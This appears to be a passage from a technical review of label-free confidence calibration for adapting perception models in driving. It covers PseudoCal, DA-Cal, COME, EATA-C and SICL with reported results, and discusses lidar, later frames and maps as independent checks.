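
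Refitting the temperature after every step would not solve the problem without labels. A detector could compute exactly the same features and scores for 100 objects on each of two streets, even though 60 are pedestrians on one street and 95 on the other. Any method that uses only the detector's inputs and outputs would assign the same average confidence on both streets, and that average would be off by at least 0.175 on one of them. True labels for about 20 objects would usually be enough to tell the streets apart. Without labels, a method has to assume something about how mistakes show up in the model's behavior.

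### Imitating errors with blended images

PseudoCal assumes that mistakes lie close to the boundaries between classes. It fits a temperature on artificial examples, using only the adapted model and unlabeled target images:

1. Take two target images that the model assigns to different classes.
2. Blend them, with 65% of the first and 35% of the second, and label the blend with the class predicted for the first.
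3. Run the model on many such blends. Some get a different prediction and count as mistakes.
4. Fit the temperature on the blends as if their labels were true.

PseudoCal blends each image with another and counts the prediction as correct if the predicted class stays the same and wrong if it changes. The class usually stays the same for images far from any class boundary and often changes for images near one. If real mistakes also lie near boundaries, the share of mistakes among the blends resembles the real share. But a hedge that the model places deep among the pedestrians also keeps its class, so PseudoCal counts a confident mistake as correct.

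Hu and colleagues tested PseudoCal on image classifiers after offline adaptation. On Office-Home, a collection of artwork and photographs in 65 classes, it lowered the average ECE of models adapted with MCC from 14.8% to 3.5%. A temperature fitted on the true target labels gave 2.0%. For models adapted with another method, BNM, ECE fell from 26.8% to 11.1%, compared with 2.2% for the temperature fitted on true labels. A developer without target labels could not have known that the BNM models were still badly calibrated.

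### A temperature for every pixel

A single temperature also treats a sunlit road and a half-hidden pedestrian alike. DA-Cal, which Li and colleagues developed for self-trained segmentation models, uses a small convolutional network to choose a temperature for each pixel from the image and the model's logits. This temperature network has no target labels to learn from. DA-Cal instead judges the temperatures by their effect on training, assuming that well-calibrated soft labels are the most useful ones for the student. Each step of training runs as follows:

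1. The teacher predicts on a source image and a target image, and the temperature network rescales its predictions into soft labels.
2. A temporary copy of the student takes one gradient step towards these soft labels.
3. The temporary copy predicts on a mixed image. Objects cut from the source image have true labels, and the rest of the image has the teacher's hard pseudo-labels.
4. The temperature network changes its weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the mixed image.
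5. DA-Cal discards the copy. The real student trains on the source image and on a second mixed image, using both hard labels and newly rescaled soft labels.

With $\psi$ for the weights of the temperature network, $\theta'$ for those of the temporary copy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for learning rates, the fourth step is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi L_{\text{mix}}\bigl(\theta' - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{soft}}(\theta',\psi)\bigr).$$

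The expression in the large brackets is the copy after its trial update. To save computation, the trial update changes only the last part of the segmentation network. Even so, DA-Cal increased DAFormer's training time from 16.2 to 22.5 hours.

Li and colleagues compared DA-Cal with other corrections on street scenes. The table gives the ECE of DAFormer, averaged over classes.

| Correction | GTA5 to Cityscapes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC |
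|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.228 |
| One temperature, from source labels | 0.103 | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| Pixel temperatures, from source labels | 0.096 | 0.159 | 0.193 |
| Average of three separately trained models | 0.091 | 0.145 | 0.177 |
| PseudoCal | 0.082 | 0.145 | 0.176 |
| PseudoCal with pixel temperatures | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.168 |
| DA-Cal | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.122 |
| Model trained on target labels | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.126 |

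A temperature from the source domain removed only 11% to 18% of the calibration error, while DA-Cal removed about half. In two of the three comparisons, DA-Cal's ECE was slightly lower than that of a model trained on true target labels. The lower ECE does not make its probabilities better overall, because its negative log-likelihood on Cityscapes after adaptation from GTA5 was worse, at 0.63 compared with 0.58.

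Pixel temperatures helped only a little when fitted on source labels or with PseudoCal, so they alone do not explain the improvement. In the adaptation from GTA5, DA-Cal also reduced the Brier score by 26%, compared with 6% for PseudoCal. The Brier score depends partly on how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions, so DA-Cal probably improved this separation too.

DA-Cal's weak point is the test in its third step. If the teacher mistakes a truck for a car, the truck gets the label "car" in the mixed image, and temperatures that help the student repeat the mistake score better on the test. Only the objects pasted from the source image provide an independent check, and they come from the old conditions. This was enough for three changes of conditions in which the model had seen target images during training. The results do not show how well the temperatures would fit weather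 that the car meets later.

The method is not very sensitive to its settings, which matters because a developer without target labels cannot tune them. When Li and colleagues varied the depth of the temperature network and a learning rate, ECE stayed between 0.057 and 0.071. In the version reported in the table, the car must run the temperature network on every image. Another version trains the temperatures into the segmentation model, so it adds no computation during use. Its ECE was 0.060.

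### Are calibrated soft labels as good as hard ones?

DA-Cal grew out of the finding that training DAFormer on uncorrected soft labels instead of hard ones improved its calibration but lowered its mIoU by 7 points. Li and colleagues attribute most of the drop to poor calibration, but they reason as if hard labels were random draws from the true class probabilities, whereas self-training always takes the most probable class.

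Soft and hard labels have very different effects on uncertain pixels. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 for road and 0.3 for sidewalk. The student minimizes its loss by predicting 0.7 for road with the soft label and 1 with the hard label. If it predicts 0.6, the soft label raises the road logit by 0.1 times the learning rate, and the hard label raises it by 0.4 times the learning rate. Even perfectly calibrated soft labels are therefore a weaker training signal than the hard labels used in practice, so a drop in accuracy does not prove the soft labels were miscalibrated.

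The ablation partly supports the explanation. With DA-Cal's temperatures, soft labels alone reached 67.5% mIoU and an ECE of 0.068, recovering 6.2 of the 7 lost points. But the temperature network can also output values below 1, which sharpen the labels and strengthen the training signal, so better calibration may not fully explain the gain. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in how training proceeds with hard and soft labels. Combining hard labels with corrected soft labels gave the best result, 69.4% mIoU and an ECE of 0.058.

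### Uncertainty as an extra option in the loss

DA-Cal needs labeled source images and hours of training. A model that adapts during use can instead be trained with a loss that doesn't reward certainty on every input. COME and EATA-C both change the loss in this way, but the evidence for their effect on confidence comes from image classification.

COME, by Zhang and colleagues, adds uncertainty as an option beside the $K$ classes. From the logits $z_k$ it computes a belief $b_k$ in each class and an uncertainty mass $u$:

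$$S=\sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e^{z_k}-1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

These values sum to 1, and $u$ is large when all the logits are small. COME minimizes the entropy of $(b_1,\dots,b_K,u)$, which it can do by moving most of the mass to one class or to $u$.

An overconfident model starts with a small $u$, so lowering this entropy would still mostly strengthen the favored class. COME therefore tries to keep $u$ close to the source model's value. If all logits are at least zero, as the method assumes, this limits confidence. The softmax probability of a class equals $b_k + u/K$, so it can be at most

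$$1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,u.$$

With 19 classes and $u = 0.2$, the limit is 0.81. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit, but it is much looser and always exceeds 0.999 for 19 classes.

In practice, COME treats the length of the logit vector as a constant when it computes the gradient, instead of comparing $u$ with the source model's value. The gradient can therefore turn the vector towards one class but does not push it to grow longer. This controls $u$ only roughly. With 19 classes and a vector of length 6, $u$ is 0.25 and confidence is 0.05 if all logits are equal. If one logit is 6 and the rest are zero, $u$ is 0.05 and confidence is 0.96. A model can therefore still become very confident without changing the length.

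Zhang and colleagues tested how well confidence separates correct predictions from mistakes. The models adapted to 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet photographs, one after another, without being reset to their source weights. The false alarm rate in the next table is the share of correct predictions flagged as uncertain when the threshold is set to flag 95% of mistakes. All figures are percentages.

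| Method | Accuracy, usual loss | Accuracy, COME | False alarms, usual loss | False alarms, COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 59.8 | 63.2 | 71.8 | 67.1 |
| EATA | 65.2 | 66.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| SAR | 30.4 | 65.1 | 80.8 | 65.7 |
| CoTTA | 56.3 | 60.5 | 69.9 | 65.7 |

The unadapted model had an accuracy of 39.8% and a false alarm rate of 68.4%. COME improved every method on both measures and kept SAR from collapsing, but its false alarm rates were at most 3 percentage points below the unadapted model's. Catching nearly all mistakes would still mean flagging two thirds of the correct predictions. The false alarm rate measures only how confidence ranks predictions, so these results do not show whether COME lowers ECE.

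In an ablation with Tent, the uncertainty mass contributed little by itself. Average accuracy was 52.8% with the usual loss, 52.7% with the new entropy alone, 60.9% with the fixed length alone and 61.2% with both. Combining the two helped more on the most difficult corruption, where accuracy rose from 25.5% with the fixed length alone to 51.7% with both.

### Agreement between a network and its parts

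EATA-C, by Tan and colleagues, keeps EATA's filters and its penalty on moving away from the source weights, but replaces the entropy loss. It compares two predictions for the same image, $\hat y$ from the full network and $\hat y_{\text{sub}}$ from a sub-network that skips some layers at random. For images that pass the filters, the loss without the penalty is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\hat y_{\text{sub}},\,\hat y_{\text{mix}}\bigr) + \alpha\, C(x)\, H(\hat y_{\text{sub}}).$$

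The first term trains the sub-network to match $\hat y_{\text{mix}}$, a blend of both networks' predictions that gives more weight to the full network's. This rewards consistency but does not directly reward certainty. In the second term, $C(x)$ is 1 if both networks predict the same class and $-1$ if they do not, so training raises confidence where they agree and lowers it where they disagree. Because the sub-network shares its weights with the full network, the updates change both.

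The following table shows accuracy and ECE, in percent, on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Transformer, accuracy | Transformer, ECE | Convolutional, accuracy | Convolutional, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.8 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| New statistics only | not tested | not tested | 33.7 | 2.7 |
| EATA | 62.6 | 14.6 | 48.4 | 14.3 |
| EATA-C | 66.7 | 5.1 | 49.5 | 5.7 |

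EATA-C was more accurate than EATA and had less than half its calibration error. With the transformer, it was the only method compared that had a lower ECE than the source model. With the convolutional network, updating only the normalization statistics gave the lowest ECE, but accuracy was 16 points lower.

Most of the improvement comes from the consistency term. In an ablation that reset the transformer before each corruption, this term alone gave an ECE of 3.3%, and adding the second term lowered it to 2.5%. In the full method, EATA's filters raised ECE from 2.6% to 3.3%. The filters save computation, but they keep only the images with the most confident predictions.

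Tan and colleagues report that EATA-C averaged 61.6% mIoU over ten rounds of ACDC street scenes, compared with 58.4% for CoTTA and 56.7% for the source model. Its mIoU rose from 59.8% in the first round to 62.3% in the last, and from 44.3% to 48.7% at night. Agreement between a network and its parts is thus a useful training signal for driving images, at least when the same images return. These accuracy figures do not show whether the lower ECE also carries over to street scenes.

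### Votes from restyled copies

A third approach leaves the adaptation method as it is and recomputes the confidence of each prediction afterwards. Nam and colleagues do this with SICL, which assumes that a correct prediction depends on what an image shows and not on its style, such as its contrast or color cast. For each image, SICL proceeds in four steps:

1. It takes the features $f$ from the network's first layer and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel. These represent the style.
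2. It makes 20 restyled copies by adding random noise to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and runs each through the rest of the network. The share of copies that keep the original prediction is $\gamma_{\text{style}}$.
3. It makes 20 more copies with the original style but with noise in the normalized features $(f-\mu)/\sigma$, which represent the content. The share that keeps the original prediction is $\gamma_{\text{content}}$.
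4. It reports the confidence $\gamma_{\text{style}}\,(1-\gamma_{\text{content}})$.

The last factor guards against a collapsed model that predicts the same class whatever the image shows. It can also lower the confidence for easy objects. If 19 of 20 restyled copies of a nearby bus keep the prediction "bus", but 12 of 20 copies with distorted content also keep it, the confidence is only 0.38.

Counting votes has an advantage for adapted models. If training only doubles every output logit, softmax confidence rises but no copy changes its predicted class, so SICL's confidence stays the same. Entropy minimization produced this kind of softmax overconfidence in the example with 100 objects.

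The next table compares SICL with other confidence corrections on corrupted photographs. It shows ECE in percent, averaged over several adaptation methods and networks, first with one corruption at a time and then with corruptions that keep changing.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, changing | CIFAR-100, constant | CIFAR-100, changing | ImageNet, constant | ImageNet, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
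| One temperature, from source labels | 21.9 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 44.4 | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Average over dropout runs | 13.8 | 15.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| PseudoCal | 13.9 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| SICL | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 10.7 | 8.4 |

SICL had the lowest average error in every column. The fixed temperature did worst on CIFAR-100 with changing corruptions, where its error was three times as high as with constant ones. On the other two datasets, it did slightly better with changing corruptions. The comparison leaves out the adapted models' uncorrected confidence, so it ranks the corrections but does not show how much any of them helped.

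SICL needs no gradients, but processing 40 copies per image takes a lot of computation. A camera at 30 frames per second would require 1,200 additional runs through almost the whole network every second. Nam and colleagues found that five copies of each kind brought ECE below 10% on CIFAR-100, which would reduce the additional runs to 300 per second.

SICL is also harder to use in driving because it scales its style noise by how much $\mu$ varies within the current batch. In a batch of one frame, $\mu$ does not vary, so all restyled copies would be identical and their predictions would always agree. Consecutive frames vary so little that their restyled copies would be nearly identical too. A vehicle would need to take the noise scale from a more varied set of images. Nam and colleagues suggest that SICL could be extended to object detection, but their experiments cover only image classification.

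### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

The same idea can be used to detect when adaptation is failing. *AETTA* (2024) estimates an adapting model's accuracy without labels by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If the predictions often change between runs, the estimated accuracy is low, and a vehicle could pause adaptation or return to the source weights. *RDumb++* also triggers resets, but its drift detectors look for changes in the predictions over time rather than estimating how many are correct.

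In its simplest form, such an estimate is the share of dropout runs that agree with the full model. With $n$ inputs, $M$ runs per input, full-model predictions $\hat y_i$ and dropout predictions $\hat y_{i,m}$, it is

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_{i,m}=\hat y_i\bigr].$$

This estimate equals the model's true accuracy only if the dropout runs agree with the model as often as the true labels do. They may agree less often. Nam and colleagues argue that dropout can remove features needed to recognize the object, so that even correct predictions change. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 without dropout, they made copies of each image by adding random noise to its features. Adding noise to the content features gave over four times the calibration error of adding it to the style features.

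Dropout runs can also agree too often. Suppose a detector reports 200 pedestrians, of which 50 are hedges and posts. If dropout changes the prediction for ten of those 50 and for none of the real pedestrians, the estimated accuracy is 95%, but the true accuracy is 75%. The other 40 mistakes go undetected because every run makes them. All the runs use the same weights and camera image, so if the model learned from its training data or its own pseudo-labels that tall, narrow shapes are pedestrians, switching off a few units does not correct the error.

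Comparing predictions across restyled copies or sub-networks also fails to detect mistakes that the predictions share. EATA-C raises the confidence of a mistake when the full network and the sub-network both make it. Training for agreement can also make agreement less informative. EATA-C trains its sub-networks to match the full network, so disagreement between them tends to fall whether or not the predictions become more accurate. If a vehicle used a monitor based on the same disagreement, the monitor would give fewer warnings as training continued, even if the model was learning mistakes.

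### Evidence from outside the model

To find mistakes that all versions of a model share, a vehicle needs evidence that does not depend on the same weights and image. P²-TTA uses the vehicle's motion as this evidence to accept or reject updates. None of the corrections above uses such evidence to set confidence, although driving offers several sources of it.

Later frames are the easiest source of substitute labels to obtain. A car at 50 km/h that detects a possible pedestrian 60 meters ahead is within 20 meters about three seconds later and has a much clearer image. The vehicle could store the early score, use the later prediction as the label and refit the temperature from many such pairs. A stationary pedestrian visible at 20 meters was probably already there when the car was 60 meters away, so later frames would also reveal some missed objects, which D-ECE ignores. But the correction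 arrives late, and a hedge that resembles a pedestrian at every distance would still get the wrong label.

A second sensor can help even if it is imperfect. Suppose earlier tests showed that lidar confirms 90% of the real pedestrians that the camera reports and 5% of the false ones. If $a$ is the unknown share of real pedestrians, lidar should confirm a share of

$$r = 0.90\,a + 0.05\,(1-a).$$

Lidar would confirm 56% of the objects on the street with 60 real pedestrians among 100, and 86% on the street with 95. The vehicle could therefore distinguish two streets that the camera model cannot. The calculation fails if the weather changes the confirmation rates. If fog lowers the rate for real pedestrians to 70%, lidar confirms only 44% of the objects on the first street, and the vehicle would estimate that 46% are real instead of 60%. Heavy fog and snow often degrade both sensors, so this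 check may be least reliable when the vehicle most needs it.

Detailed maps could provide labels for fixed structures. A vehicle with an accurate position estimate could project the mapped road edges, buildings and poles into the camera image and compare them with the segmentation to measure the calibration error for those classes in the current weather. Roadworks and position errors would add false labels. Maps contain no pedestrians or moving cars, so correcting the model's confidence in them would require assuming that it has changed in the same way as its confidence in buildings and poles.
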